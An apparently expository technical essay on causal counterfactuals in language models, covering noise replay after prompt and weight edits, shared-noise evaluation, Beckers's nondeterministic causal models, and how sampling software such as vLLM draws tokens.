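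The average effects did not require the original noise. The noise after the word "male" is independent of everything before it, so many fresh continuations after "female" would give the same average income as replay. Dropping people with no income makes this slightly inexact, because it selects runs by their outcome. The claim about what *most* men would have earned does depend on the original noise, because it counts individuals. Replay under the Gumbel-max model is biased towards the original token, so it tends to leave more incomes unchanged than fresh runs would. Another mechanism with the same probabilities could give a different count.

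### Changing the network

Ravfogel and colleagues kept the prompt and altered the network. They wanted to know whether techniques that are supposed to change one aspect of a model leave the rest alone. They tested three:

- MEMIT, which rewrites a fact by making a small change to the weights of the MLPs. They used it to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
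- Steering, which shifts the network's intermediate states while it runs. One version was meant to make the model more truthful. The other, fitted on 15,000 pairs of biographies, made the states for men's biographies resemble those for women's.
- Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions.

For each pair of original and altered networks, the original network continued the first five words of 500 random sentences from English Wikipedia for up to 25 tokens. The researchers inferred the sampling noise from each continuation and replayed it through the altered network. Few of the sentences had anything to do with museums or koalas, so a precise edit should have left nearly all of the continuations unchanged.

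MEMIT changed the sentences least, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent. The paper's appendix lists five randomly chosen sentences for each altered network, and the last column of the table shows how many of them stayed the same.

| Change | Network | Edit distance | Unchanged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Louvre | GPT2-XL | 10–15% | 4 of 5 |
| MEMIT, koalas | GPT2-XL | 10–15% | 4 of 5 |
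| Steering, gender | GPT2-XL | higher | 0 of 5 |
| Steering, gender | Llama 3 8B | higher | 0 of 5 |
| Steering, honesty | Llama 3 8B | higher | 0 of 5 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B | higher | 0 of 5 |

The researchers tested MEMIT only on GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, because they could not get its edits to work on Llama 3 8B. The comparison between techniques is therefore partly a comparison between models. Instruction tuning is also an odd choice for a test of side effects, because it is meant to change how a model writes in general.

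The gender steering is more worrying. The appendix shows five biographies of professors from the steered GPT2-XL. The professor's university changed in four of them. "He" did not become "she" in any of them, and "she" became "he" in one.

A second experiment tested the Louvre edit on sentences it was supposed to change. The researchers generated 75 sentences with the original GPT2-XL that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre, then produced their counterfactuals with the edited network. The Louvre was now in Rome in 54.6 per cent of the counterfactuals, and the other 45.4 per cent still named Paris. Other details often changed too. A sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

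The 54.6 per cent figure is not the edit's success rate, partly because three of the thirteen prompts already contained the word "Paris", so those sentences could still mention Paris whatever the edited network did. Selecting sentences that mention Paris also selects noise that favours "Paris". Suppose the original network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Rome" 0.2, and the edit changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. A fresh run of the edited network produces "Rome" 60 per cent of the time, but replaying the runs that originally produced "Paris" gives "Rome" only 50 per cent of the time. Replay gives the right figure for how those particular sentences would have changed, but fresh runs are a better test of whether the edit worked.

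### Side effects and compounding

It is unclear how much of the drift in the Wikipedia sentences is a side effect of the edit and how much comes from slight differences in token choice, which Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge accumulate quickly as the text gets longer.

When the noise is fixed, the first token that differs must be an effect of the edit to the network, barring rounding errors, because the prompt, the noise and the preceding text are all the same. With fresh noise, the difference could also be due to chance. After that first token, the edited network is also reading different text, so later differences can come from the edit, the changed text, or both. In the koala experiment, a sentence that had placed a species in "south-eastern Mexico" placed it in "south-eastern Switzerland" after the edit. The next region then changed from northern Central America to northern Italy.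 Given the text with "Switzerland", the unedited network would probably not have continued with Central America either.

If the two networks pick different tokens at 1 per cent of the steps where the text so far is identical, a 25-token continuation stays unchanged roughly 78 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent it stays unchanged 28 per cent of the time, and at 10 per cent only 7 per cent. In the appendix's sample for MEMIT, eight of ten sentences were unchanged, which fits a rate of about 1 per cent. For steering and instruction tuning, all twenty sentences changed, so the rate is probably well above 5 per cent.

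So the edit distances probably exaggerate how much each technique changed the network, but a perfectly precise edit would have caused no first difference. Chatzi and colleagues changed only one token and did not edit the network. Their experiment gives an idea of how far the text can drift through compounding alone.

We could separate the two causes by switching back to the original network after the first difference and measuring how far the text still diverges. We could also give both networks the original sentence and compare their next-token distributions at each position. This second test requires no sampling, noise or counterfactuals, and it would also detect changes in probability that did not change the chosen token.

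A control for rounding errors would also help. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) criticises studies that restart a model partway through a text without measuring how much the restart changes the output. The control here would be to replay the inferred noise through the unaltered network, which should reproduce every sentence exactly.

### Giving different models the same noise

Corvelo Benz and colleagues had pairs of language models answer each test question using the same sampling noise, a method they call coupled generation. The method doesn't change either model's probability of answering correctly.

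Let $A$ and $B$ be the two models' scores on a question $s$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any two random quantities,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}(A \mid s) + \mathrm{Var}(B \mid s) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid s)$$

With independent noise, the covariance on a given question is zero. Sharing the noise leaves the separate variances of $A$ and $B$ unchanged, so

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{indep}}(A-B \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(A-B \mid s) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(A,B \mid s)$$

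If the models tend to be right or wrong together when they share noise, the covariance is positive and the difference in their scores varies less.

Over a whole test, variance also arises because the gap between the models is wider on some questions than on others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data variance, and calls the variance from sampling prediction variance. Shared noise reduces only the prediction variance, by twice the average covariance within a question. Corvelo Benz and colleagues write their identity in terms of the overall covariance, which also includes the effect of some questions being hard for both models. That effect is the same with independent noise, so it should not count towards the reduction in variance.

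Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two models answer it correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. With independent noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the stronger model is right whenever the weaker one is, so the covariance is 0.6 − 0.42 = 0.18 and the variance falls to 0.45 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.09. The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so shared noise reduces it by 80 per cent on this question. If both models were copies of the same network, their answers would always match under shared noise, and one pair of runs per question would be enough.

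The experiments tested this on six Llama models: three with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered every question in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, ten times. On the college computer science questions, estimating the difference between the 1B and 3B models to within about 0.034 took 40 per cent fewer samples when the models shared the same sampling noise. For the most similar pairs of models, the reduction reached 75 per cent.

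Very different models gained nothing from shared noise, because their scores were almost uncorrelated. Among 28 pairs of models from Alibaba's Qwen family, shared noise saved at least 10 per cent of the samples for about 40 per cent of pairs on the computer science questions, 61 per cent on GSM8K (school maths problems) and 32 per cent on HumanEval (programming problems). Programs are much longer than the single letters and numbers that the other two tests asked for, so compounding may explain why the fewest pairs gained on HumanEval.

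None of this requires a counterfactual. People who run simulations have long used common random numbers for the same purpose, and *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports that in an economic simulation, too, pairing helps when the outcomes are positively correlated. One-token answers don't even require sampling, because we can read each model's probability of a right answer directly from the network, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note for questions with two options. Pairing is more useful for longer answers, where we can't add up the probabilities of all the correct ones.

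### Ties and rankings

Shared noise can change the win rates themselves when a judge compares two models' replies. Suppose there are two possible replies, one better than the other, and the models give the better one with probabilities $p$ and $q$. With independent noise, the first model wins with probability $p(1-q)$. With shared noise and a stable sampler, it wins with probability $p-q$ if $p$ is larger and never otherwise, because more of the comparisons are ties.

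With two models, this can't reverse the ranking, since wins minus losses come to $p-q$ either way. With three it can. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two questions, and each model's win-rate is its average against the other two:

| Model | Chance of better reply, question 1 | Chance of better reply, question 2 | Average chance | Win-rate, independent noise | Win-rate, shared noise |
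|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with independent noise, but with shared noise model 1 ranks first and model 2 last, which matches the order of their average chances of giving the better reply. Model 3 does well with independent noise because of the first question, where all three models are close to even and many wins come from luck.

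The reversal depends on giving no credit for ties. If a tie counts as half a win, each model's score in this example depends only on its average chance of giving the better reply, and the models rank 1, 3, 2 under both kinds of noise. Evaluators worried about lucky wins could therefore change how they count ties without changing the sampler, at least when there are only two possible replies.

In the experiment, the Llama models answered 500 questions from real chats ten times each, and GPT-4o chose the better reply or declared a tie. With independent noise, the full 8B model and its 8-bit version ranked joint first, with win-rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared noise, their win-rates were 0.367 and 0.356, only the full model ranked first, and ties between the two rose by 24 per cent.

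Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that some apparent advantages in existing rankings may come from the randomness of generation. But the tie rule probably affected their own rankings too. A model with a near-copy among its rivals wins less often under shared noise, because the two tie more often. The win-rates of the four versions of the 8B model fell by 0.012 to 0.026 under shared noise, while those of the 3B and 1B models fell by 0.004 or less. Compression is not normally expected to improve a model, yet in the Mistral family, the full version of one model had tied with its two compressed versions and fell behind both under shared noise. A Qwen model likewise fell behind its own 8-bit version.

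A win-rate under shared noise depends on how the runs are paired, unlike the benchmark scores. With two possible replies, stability determines the win-rate, but with more than two, different stable samplers can give different win-rates. Beckers points out that a single nondeterministic causal model represents the language model under all of these sampling methods. A ranking that changes with the sampling method therefore reflects the sampler as well as the language models.

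### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and direct replications on newer ones are hard to find. The newest model Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested was Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, which they ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. It ranked first among the Qwen models with either kind of noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) builds on the token-level method but works with the meaning of an agent's actions.

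McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) wrote the closest follow-up to the work on inferred noise, *Gumbel Machine*. They wanted to show students an improved version of their own writing. Their program infers noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, changes the prompt to ask for a different score, and generates a new text using the same noise multiplied by a factor $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new text closer to the student's.

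On 4,689 summaries written by schoolchildren, the noise method produced new texts whose similarity to the old ones was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the requested score and the one an automatic grader gave was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A rival method that replaces selected words kept the texts more similar, at 0.50, but its agreement was only 0.10. On essays by university students learning English, the noise method did best on both measures, with a similarity of 0.48 and an agreement of 0.40.

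This experiment uses correlated samples but makes no claim about what would have happened. A student wrote the original text, so there was no sampling noise to recover. Multiplying fresh Gumbel noise by $\beta$ has the same effect as sampling at temperature $\beta$, so any value other than 1 also changes the model's ordinary distribution. The prompt includes the student's text and an instruction to stay close to it, which also accounts for some of the similarity.

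Outsiders can't run these experiments on the strongest commercial models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes simulations that used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with matching seeds. The seeds fixed the random events in the simulated world but not the token sampling on the companies' servers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that companies could use coupled generation in their internal tests, or share next-token probabilities with the platforms that rank their models.

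## Language models as nondeterministic causal models

Beckers does without noise variables. A nondeterministic causal model has a set of variables, a graph without loops and a probability distribution that obeys the Markov factorisation. A variable's parents determine how likely each of its values is, but nothing in the model determines which value occurs. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, began with a version without probabilities, in which each equation lists the possible values of a variable given its parents' values, and then replaced the lists with probabilities.

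Pearl's abduction step is used to infer the noise, so without noise Beckers needs another way to carry information from the actual run into the counterfactual one.

### The update rule

Suppose a variable $W$ had the value $w$ while its parents had the values $pa$. Beckers replaces the probabilities of $W$ with updated ones:

$$
P^{\text{upd}}(w' \mid pa') =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } pa' = pa \text{ and } w' = w \\
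0 & \text{if } pa' = pa \text{ and } w' \neq w \\
P(w' \mid pa') & \text{if } pa' \neq pa
\end{cases}
$$

If a variable's parents keep their actual values, the variable keeps its actual value. For any other parent values, its original probabilities still apply. After updating every variable this way, we make the intervention and multiply the updated probabilities together.

In the toy model with the die, someone asked "Is blue your favourite colour?" and the model wrote "No". We want the probability that it would have written "Yes" if the prompt had been "Do you like blue?" The prompt is the reply's only parent, and we have changed it, so we use the model's original probability of "Yes" given the new prompt, which is two thirds. The probability was one half when we treated the die as a noise variable.

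Keeping the actual value prevents an obvious mistake. Suppose a fair coin landed heads, and we ask how it would have landed had everything been as it was. The answer should be heads, but if we tossed the coin again to find out, we would get heads only half the time. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, give a counterexample of this kind to a passage in which Pearl applies the three steps directly to a model with probabilities on its variables. They credit Beckers with finding the error.

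Both parts of Beckers's rule apply when a token is edited halfway through a reply. Chatzi and colleagues changed "blue" to "purple" in "My favorite color is blue". The first four tokens stay the same because their parents did not change. Every later token has "purple" among its parents, so the model resamples it. Under Beckers's rule, the ordinary run, which went on to ask for the user's favourite colour, is therefore a genuine counterfactual. The version about lavender is also possible, but its resemblance to the original does not give it priority under the rule.

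### One independent draw for every text

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers proves that the update rule matches a structural causal model in which each variable has a separate noise value for every possible setting of its parents, and all these values are independent. Each entry in the lookup tables that list a token for every possible text is then a separate random draw. The actual run reveals one entry and gives no information about the others.

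A sampler could come close to this by hashing the text so far at each step and using the result to seed its random number generator. The same text would always get the same token, but any change to the text would lead to an unrelated draw. So Beckers's answers are among those that Pearl's method allows, and we cannot rule them out from the token probabilities alone.

Galhotra and Halpern separately reached the same answers by assuming that a variable's outcomes under different settings of its parents are independent. This assumption gives every counterfactual probability a single value instead of a range. Beckers also finds it in older work, including a brief suggestion by the statistician Philip Dawid, a prominent critic of counterfactuals.

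Galhotra and Halpern warn that the independence assumption can fail, because a hidden variable may influence what the outcome would be under several different parent settings and so make those outcomes dependent. The noise that Chatzi and colleagues store is such a variable, since replaying it determines the token for any text. The assumption is therefore false for a Gumbel-max sampler if the sampler's random numbers belong in the causal model. Beckers leaves them out and regards the unrevealed entries of the lookup table as artefacts of the mathematics, and independence as a formal device that makes them irrelevant.

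The two kinds of model differ only on some compound statements. One example is the probability that the toy model would have said "Yes" to the second prompt *and* would have said "No" to that same prompt. The structural model gives zero, because a lookup table has one entry per prompt. Under the 2024 definition, the two statements describe separate possibilities, so their probabilities multiply to give 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Beckers shows that the most common compound quantities in the literature are unaffected.

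### Why a new prompt means a fresh run

Beckers calls the following rule the simple semantics. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $y$ the reply and $x^*$ a different prompt. The probability that the reply would have been $y^*$ is

$$P^*(y^* \mid y, x, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary output probability, and the original reply does not appear in it. If 30 per cent of runs on the food question give "Pizza", the counterfactual probability of "Pizza" is 0.3, whatever the original reply about colours was.

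To prove that a language model obeys this rule, Beckers writes the prompt and reply as one sequence of tokens $T_1, \dots, T_k$. The first $\ell$ tokens copy the prompt. The parents of each later token $T_i$ are all the tokens before it. The proof then takes four steps:

1. By the Markov factorisation, the ordinary probability of a reply to $x^*$ is the product of the factors $P(t^*_i \mid t^*_1, \dots, t^*_{i-1})$ for every $i$ after $\ell$.
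2. The counterfactual probability is a product of the same form, with the updated factor for each token in place of the original one.
3. An updated factor differs from the original only if all the token's parents have their actual values. But those parents include the $\ell$ tokens of the prompt, and at least one of them has changed.
4. So every updated factor equals the original factor, and the two products are equal.

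Even if the new reply begins with the same words as the old one, the changed prompt is still among the parents of every token that follows.

The simple semantics would fail if the prompt were only an *ancestor* of each token and not a parent. In a model where each token depends only on the one before it, a new prompt might happen to lead to the same first word. The second word's only parent would then have its actual value, so the rule would keep the second word. Beckers points out that the simple semantics fails in general for Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

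### Three levels become one

All three levels of Pearl's hierarchy now give the same probabilities for a change of prompt. Observing the prompt $x^*$ is equivalent to setting the prompt to $x^*$ because the prompt is a root of the graph, so no outside cause can affect both the prompt and the reply. Setting the prompt to $x^*$ is equivalent to imagining that it had been $x^*$ instead, by the theorem.

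Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Beckers's theorem does not contradict this, because it relies on an assumption in addition to the data. Leaving out the noise has the same effect as choosing the structural model with independent entries from the many that fit the probabilities.

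The collapse also holds only for the entire prompt. In a log of chats, "blue" may follow a mention of the sea more or less often than it would if somebody inserted the sea into other people's prompts. Imagining an edit in the middle of a reply also differs from setting it, because imagining keeps the reply's earlier tokens while setting allows them to vary from run to run.

Beckers adds that the statements differ in meaning even though their numbers are identical. A prediction about the food question concerns what will happen if somebody asks it, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened if somebody had asked it on an occasion when nobody did.

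Anyone who can send prompts to a model can estimate these counterfactuals, including for commercial models whose code is hidden. About 400 runs are enough to estimate the probability of a particular answer to within five percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. This method suits yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and problems with a numerical answer. The exact text of a long reply is too improbable to estimate this way, but we can still count how often replies have a particular feature, such as recommending a visit to the doctor.

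At temperature zero, Pearl's method and Beckers's rule agree. The reply is then a function of the prompt, $y = f(x)$, and does not depend on the noise. Pearl's method therefore returns $f(x^*)$ for every possible noise value. Beckers's rule also returns $f(x^*)$, because the ordinary distribution gives that reply a probability of one. Beckers proves more generally that a deterministic model whose outcome does not depend on its noise has an equivalent nondeterministic model.

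### Building in a preference without noise

In the three-token example, the simple semantics gives the new prompt's own probabilities, 0.4 for token 0 and 0.6 for token 2, as Lally and colleagues wanted. The Gumbel-max model gave 0.35 and 0.65.

Some tasks do call for a counterfactual that stays close to the original reply. Beckers handles these with a selection function, which takes the observed value, the actual parents and the new parents, and returns the set of values to consider. We then restrict the ordinary distribution to that set and rescale it:

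$$P_S(w' \mid pa^*) = P\big(w' \mid pa^*,\; W \in S(w, pa, pa^*)\big)$$

By definition, the set includes the observed value, and it contains only that value when the parents have not changed. If the set contains every value, we get the simple semantics back. For counterfactual stability, the set contains the observed value and every value whose probability rose by a larger factor than the observed value's did.

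Beckers illustrates the difference with 1,000 outcomes that are equally likely on both prompts. Under the simple semantics, the observed outcome has a counterfactual probability of 0.001. No other outcome became more likely relative to it, so the stable set contains only that outcome, and its counterfactual probability is 1. The table also includes the two-token example, where A was observed and a new prompt changed the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each.

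| Example | Quantity | Simple semantics | Stable selection | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens, token 1 observed | Chance of token 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 equally likely outcomes | Chance of the same outcome | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tokens, A observed | Chance of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Beckers argues from the three-token case that the Gumbel-max model adds constraints beyond stability that have no clear motivation. The two-token case suggests a motivation for some of them. Under the stable selection function, an observed A stays A half the time, and an observed B always stays B because its probability rose by the larger factor. Since the original prompt produces A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the average probability of A after the change is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.3, but the new prompt gives A a probability of 0.5. Under the Gumbel-max model, an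 observed A stays A with probability 0.83, which makes the average 0.5.

Even when the probabilities are correct, a selection function can produce counterfactuals whose frequencies do not match them. This may be acceptable if we only want examples that meet some condition, but it is a problem if we read the results as the share of actual replies that would have changed.

Selection functions do have an advantage for whole replies. We saw that stability at each token can still turn "Blue sea" into "Green sky", which stability for whole replies forbids. If we treat the reply as a single variable, we can exclude "Green sky", leaving "Blue sea" and "Green sea" with probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31. For real replies, we could run the model on the new prompt and discard the replies that stability forbids, provided we can compute each reply's probability on both prompts. This will take a great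 many runs if the allowed replies are very improbable together.

### Selecting for explanations

Beckers also proposes a selection function for finding counterfactual explanations, the small changes of prompt that would have led to a very different reply:

$$S(y, x, x^*) = \Big\{\, y' : \frac{d(y', y)}{d(x^*, x)} \geq \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; P(y \mid x) \leq P(y' \mid x^*) \Big\}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between texts, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold above 1. The new reply must differ from the old one by at least $\varepsilon$ times as much as the prompts differ. It must also be at least as likely given the new prompt as the old reply was given the original prompt.

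As written, this does not satisfy Beckers's definition of a selection function. The set must include the observed reply $y$, but the distance from $y$ to itself is zero, so $y$ never qualifies. The set can also be empty, which leaves the restricted probabilities undefined. Explicitly adding $y$ to the set, as Beckers does for the stable set, fixes both problems.

Restricting the distribution to replies very different from the original would also hide how likely those replies were. Suppose only one in a thousand replies to the new prompt is very different. After the restriction, such replies become certain or, if we also keep $y$, far more likely than before. The restricted distribution can supply an example of a different reply, but to judge whether the change of prompt explains anything, we need to know how likely such replies were before the restriction, which the simple semantics provides.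 Beckers presents the function as a proposal and has not yet tested it.

### When the new prompt contains part of the answer

In Beckers's proof, both prompts have the same length. The cases below are not in Beckers's papers, but we can work them out from the definitions.

Suppose the prompt was "What is your favourite colour?" and the model wrote "Blue, like the sea." What would it have written if the prompt had been "What is your favourite colour? Blue,"? In both cases, the network reads the same tokens before it writes the word after "Blue,". If a token's only parents are the tokens before it, those parents all keep their actual values, so the update rule makes "like the sea" certain. Under the simple semantics, the model samples again and might just as well write "because it is calming".

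Suppose the original prompt ended with "Be brief." and we ask what the model would have written if the prompt had stopped just before those words. If the graph does not record where the prompt ended, the update rule treats "Be brief." as the model's output for the shortened prompt, which implies that the model would certainly have written "Be brief." itself.

To avoid this, a graph that covers prompts of every length must include whether each token was typed or sampled. Suppose a row of slots holds the prompt and the remaining slots are empty. $T_i$ copies slot $i$ if it is full, and otherwise the model samples $T_i$. The answer depends on which slots count as parents of $T_i$.

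| Parents of each token | Prompt extended with "Blue," | Prompt without "Be brief." |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tokens | Old reply continues | Model writes "Be brief." |
| Earlier tokens and the token's own slot | Old reply continues | Fresh draw |
| Earlier tokens and the whole prompt | Fresh draw | Fresh draw |

In the middle row, the draw is fresh unless the model writes the deleted words itself, in which case the old reply would follow. Only the last row satisfies the simple semantics in every case. Beckers treats the prompt as a single variable, so making the whole prompt a parent is a natural way to complete the definition. Beckers also defines parents by the arrows in the graph, and allows an arrow even where the child's probabilities don't depend on the parent. But the proof then depends on our having drawn that arrow, because the network computes the same distribution for the same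 text wherever the prompt ended.

We could also describe the change as forcing the model to begin its reply with "Blue,". The actual reply already began that way, so by consistency it stays the same. The same sequence of tokens thus leads to two answers, depending on whether we say the user typed the word or the model was forced to write it.

Most chat products avoid the problem because their software inserts special tokens between the user's text and the reply. If the user types "Blue," it goes before those tokens and the sequence changes. The problem remains for models that simply continue a text and for services that let developers write the start of a reply.

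### Text the network no longer reads

Every network has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in. When a conversation exceeds the window, some programs delete the oldest text. Only the remaining tokens are then parents of the next token.

If the program deleted the changed word before the reply began, the network never received that word, so it could not have influenced the reply. Every parent of every reply token has its actual value, and the update rule therefore keeps the whole reply. This result is more sensible here than that of the simple semantics, under which the reply would still be drawn afresh.

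Suppose instead that the word is still in the window for the first reply token but not for the second. The original reply was "Blue sea", and on the new prompt "Blue" has probability 0.5. Given "Blue", the next word is "sea" with probability 0.5 on either prompt. Under the simple semantics, the model would have written "Blue sea" with probability 0.25. Under the update rule, if the model writes "Blue" again, all the parents of the second token have their actual values, so "sea" is certain. The probability of "Blue sea" is therefore 0.5.

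An arrow from the whole prompt to every token would again make the theorem hold, but it is much harder to justify here, because Beckers wants the variables and arrows of a causal model to correspond to something real, and the program has discarded this text.

This applies only when the program removes the text and recomputes the states that depended on it. If it deletes old tokens but keeps the stored states of later ones, the deleted tokens can still affect the output. Some networks also limit how far back each attention layer can reach, but a later layer can still read states that carry information from further back.

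### Two prompts with the same distribution

If we remove the noise variable from Chatzi and colleagues' graph, the next-token distribution $D_i$ becomes the token's only parent. If two prompts produce exactly the same distribution, the update rule keeps the token.

Beckers's counterfactuals can depend on which intermediate steps the graph includes. Suppose two different prompts both give "Heads" and "Tails" a probability of exactly 0.5, and the model wrote "Heads" on the first. If the token's parents are the earlier tokens, the model would have written "Heads" on the second with probability 0.5. If the token's parent is the distribution $D_i$, the model would certainly have written "Heads". Both graphs describe the same program and agree on every ordinary probability. In the shared-noise models, adding or removing $D_i$ doesn't change the counterfactual, since the noise and the text still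 determine the same token.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last token. The network computes the logits from this state, so the result is closely related to the question of how often two prompts share a distribution. For any two prompts, the distance between their states is such a smooth function of the network's parameters that it is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly thin set of parameter values. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states. Random initialisation lands in the thin set with probability zero, and the paper proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not move the network into it.

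They also looked for collisions directly. Among 100,000 prompts, which gave about five billion pairs, no two led to the same state in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

The theorem is about states, but in exact arithmetic the remaining steps to the next-token distribution probably preserve most of the distinction between prompts. Softmax discards only a constant added to every logit, so two prompts would share a full distribution only by a rare coincidence. In practice, samplers often truncate the distribution and computers round, so different prompts can end up with the same distribution.

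Truncating the distribution is fairly harmless by itself. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, two prompts that both give "Paris" a probability above 0.9 end up with the same distribution, in which "Paris" is certain. A fresh draw then also gives "Paris", so the two graphs agree. If two or more tokens remain, their exact probabilities will almost always differ between prompts.

Rounding can make those probabilities equal. Suppose a program stores logits in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If top-k sampling leaves two tokens with logits in that range, their logits must differ by a multiple of 0.125. Any two prompts that leave the same two tokens, with the same token ahead by 0.5, will give them the same probabilities, about 0.62 and 0.38. Because so few gaps are possible, such matches should not be unusual among similar prompts.

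Existing tests of rounding compare the states, which consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers and are much harder to make equal. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored the network's weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the states themselves and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Neither study compared the distributions that matter here, which are those that remain after top-k or top-p sampling.

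A match between the distributions usually preserves only one token. The prompts still differ at the next step, so the network will normally produce different distributions and the model samples again.

### The jump at the original prompt

Beckers's rule makes the actual reply certain if we suppose the prompt was unchanged, but if we suppose it had one comma fewer, the whole reply is sampled again, even if the comma hardly affects the probabilities.

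Suppose that, in the earlier model with 1,000 equally likely outcomes, removing the comma raises one outcome's probability from 0.001 to 0.0011 and lowers another's to 0.0009. If we observed one of the other 998, the chance that the model would have produced it without the comma is 0.001 under Beckers's simple semantics and 1/1.0001, or about 0.9999, under the Gumbel-max formula. As the edit's effect on the probabilities approaches zero, the Gumbel-max answer approaches 1, while Beckers's answer stays at 0.001 unless the prompt is exactly the original, in which case it is 1.

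We should expect the jump if each token is irreducibly random, because the first run then doesn't determine which tokens would follow any other text, however similar. Those who think the sampler's state was a fact about that occasion, and would have been the same without the comma, will find the jump implausible.

Nondeterminism affects how we should look for explanations. Beckers suggests judging a small change to the prompt by the probability that it would have led to a very different reply. Suppose a model answers "Heads" or "Tails" with equal probability, whether or not the prompt contains a certain comma. Given the prompt with the comma, it wrote "Heads". Without the comma, it would have written "Tails" with probability 0.5, so the comma looks like an important cause. But a second run on the original prompt also gives "Tails" half the time. If we subtract that rate, the comma's apparent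 effect falls to zero.

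## What the sampler does in practice, and which causal model describes it

The shared-noise methods assume that the sampler was in some state on the original occasion, and that a different prompt would not have changed that state. We can check this against the software. Almost all computers are deterministic, so a program that samples tokens has to compute numbers that only look random.

### From a seed to a token

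A pseudo-random number generator is a fixed rule that turns one internal state into the next and outputs a number each time. The seed sets the first state. A toy generator might multiply its state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From the seed 7 it moves to 6, 1, 8 and 11. Dividing these by 16 gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875, which look random, but the seed 7 will always produce them. Real generators have much larger states. The one PyTorch uses on CPUs holds 632 words of 32 bits each, according to Frank in the PyTorch forum thread *Bug in torch.multinomial*. The seed can be the time of day, a number written into the code or a number the user sends.

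A sampling routine then turns the generator's output into a token. Many operators serve language models with vLLM, an open-source program. Its routine, in *topk topp sampler*, draws an exponential noise value for every token, divides each token's probability by its noise and picks the token with the largest result. This is the race from the Gumbel-max model. A token's waiting time is its noise divided by its probability, so the token with the largest ratio of probability to noise finishes first.

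Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at two successive steps. For each token, the program takes the negative logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1, which gives an exponential noise value. It then divides the token's probability by its noise and writes the token with the larger ratio. At the first step, the toy generator's numbers give A a noise of 0.98 and B a noise of 2.77. The ratios are 0.61 and 0.14, so the program writes A. At the second step, the noise values are 0.69 and 0.37 and the ratios are 0.87 and 1.07, so it writes B. Anyone who knew the seed, the probabilities and the routine could have predicted "A B".

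### Which routines programs use

Other sources support Corvelo Benz and colleagues' finding that standard software uses the Gumbel-max model. According to its documentation, JAX, a numerical library from Google, uses the Gumbel-max trick to draw from a list of probabilities, and the caller has to supply the random key each time. The company Modular has a similar routine, *gumbel_sampling_gpu*.

Their claim about PyTorch holds for drawing one token at a time, which is what language models need. *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial (#86342)*, a PyTorch developers' note, describes a code change that sends all single draws through a fast routine originally meant for sampling without replacement. Drawing several samples with replacement still uses different code. In *Odd result using multinomial num_samples 1 vs larger sizes*, a forum user reports that the same seed and probabilities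 gave item 10 when requesting one sample, but item 13 first when requesting several.

vLLM also has several routines and chooses between them by hardware and settings:

| Situation | Routine in vLLM |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU, no top-k or top-p | Gumbel-max |
| Nvidia GPU, top-k or top-p, no seeds in the batch | FlashInfer's top-k/top-p routine, if available |
| Nvidia GPU, top-k or top-p, at least one seed in the batch | Gumbel-max |
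| Most ordinary processors | Gumbel-max |
| One type of AMD GPU with AMD's sampling library, no top-k or top-p, no seeds | Gumbel-max, with one list of noise for the whole batch |

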